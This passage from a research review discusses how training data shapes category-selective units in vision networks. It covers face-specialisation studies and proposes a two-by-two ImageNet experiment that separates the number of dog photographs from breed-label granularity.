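Researchers have varied training more systematically for faces than for dogs, mainly because they want to know why human brains have regions specialised for faces. Like dogs, faces look similar to one another and have many fine labels, in their case one for each person.

An untrained network provides a baseline for measuring the effect of training data. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) measured how an AlexNet with randomly permuted weights responded to faces and 15 other kinds of image. Some units in its last convolutional layer responded selectively to faces, as reported in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* adds that, in earlier studies, networks with random weights could support some image classification. If some dog-selective units also exist before training,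 only the increase in their number after training needs an explanation based on data.

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two without being designed to. Other categories also separated, to varying degrees. This makes it plausible that some units in a network trained on ImageNet would specialise in dogs even if the network had no branches.

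But training on faces adds many photographs and many fine labels at once, so it has the same ambiguity as ImageNet's dogs. A network that only had to decide whether a picture contains a face would help separate the two. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on combinations of tasks that included both this coarse decision and the identification of individual people. They studied why people see faces in objects by comparing the networks with recordings of human brain activity. Counting the face units in these networks would provide evidence on label granularity.

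*Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) instead varied how much experience networks had with faces. People recognise upright faces better than upside-down ones, and faces from their own group better than others. In the networks, both effects grew with more experience of upright faces from one group. The frequency of faces in training therefore seems to affect how specialised a network becomes, although these effects concern its performance, not the number or arrangement of its units. More experience can also mean more people as well as more photographs of each, and every additional person adds a label.

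Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that separate modules in small artificial networks specialised only if the features of the environment were separable, and did so more readily if the network had few resources. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that competition for limited capacity affects what units represent. It also suggests that a branch of a network will not specialise in dogs merely because the branch exists and dogs are common in the training data.

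### A two-by-two design for dogs

Separating the effect of the number of dog photographs from the effect of how finely they are labeled requires four networks of the same design. One is trained on ImageNet-1k as published, and the other three on versions that change the number of dog photographs, the fineness of their labels, or both.

| | A label for each breed | One "dog" label |
|---|---|---|
| About 145,000 dog photographs | A: ImageNet-1k as published | B: the same photographs with merged labels |
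| About 14,500 dog photographs | C: a tenth of the photographs of each breed | D: the same tenth with merged labels |

If only the frequency of dogs matters, A and B should have equally many dog units, and more than C and D. If only granularity matters, A and C should have equally many, and more than B and D. If dogs form a cluster because they look alike, all four networks should have one, even D, which was trained on data where only about 1% of the photographs show dogs.

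Both properties could matter, and the design can measure each. Suppose the networks have 60, 30, 40 and 20 dog units, in the order A to D. These numbers are invented for illustration:

effect of frequency = ((A − C) + (B − D)) / 2 = (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 units

effect of granularity = ((A − B) + (C − D)) / 2 = (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 units

In this example, breed labels add 30 units when dogs are common but only 20 when rare. We have reason to expect such a difference because, in the loss calculation, telling breeds apart can reduce the total loss ten times as much in A as in C.

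Side effects of these changes could easily spoil the comparison. Removing dog photographs makes the training set smaller, so other photographs should replace them. Merging the breeds reduces the number of labels from 1,000 to 883 and creates one enormous class, which could affect the last layer as Fang and colleagues describe. Merging a different group of classes, such as the devices, in another network would show whether any large merger has the same effect.

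All four networks also need the same analysis set, with a balanced mix of animals and objects. Each network should be trained several times, since clusters can change from run to run. The smaller training sets should keep every breed, because removing breeds would reduce variety as well as frequency. Low variety has its own effects. For example, the networks that Uselis and colleagues trained on few colours and shapes relied on misleading features.

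The existing studies each cover part of this design or change something else:

| Comparison | Number of photographs of the subject | Fineness of labels | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and Places (Bau and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues) | Changes | Changes | Concepts that match single units |
| Exact and broad labels (Nguyen and Kornblith) | Fixed | Changes | Clusters of images |
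| Natural and shuffled hierarchy (Nguyen and Kornblith) | Fixed | Fixed, but labels group different things | Clusters of images |
| Canonical photographs in a new class (Nguyen and colleagues) | Nearly fixed, apart from altered copies | Changes for five classes | Images computed for output units |
| Faces and objects together (Dobs and colleagues) | Changes | Changes | Separation of faces from objects |
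| Amount of face experience (Guy and colleagues) | Changes | May change | Effects on recognition |

The comparison of exact and broad labels comes closest, because both conditions fall in one row of the design. But it covers four kinds of dog instead of 118, in sets where dogs were no more common than other subjects. No experiment in the table reduces the number of dog photographs while keeping the breed labels and then looks for dog units, though other researchers may have done so.

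Studies with other aims already provide parts of this design. *Auxiliary Learning as a step towards Artificial General Intelligence* includes a version of ImageNet-1k without dogs. Wen and colleagues' broad-group networks roughly correspond to B, and their exact-class networks to A, but with fewer classes. Running Network Dissection on such a pair would show whether breed labels increase the number of dog units.
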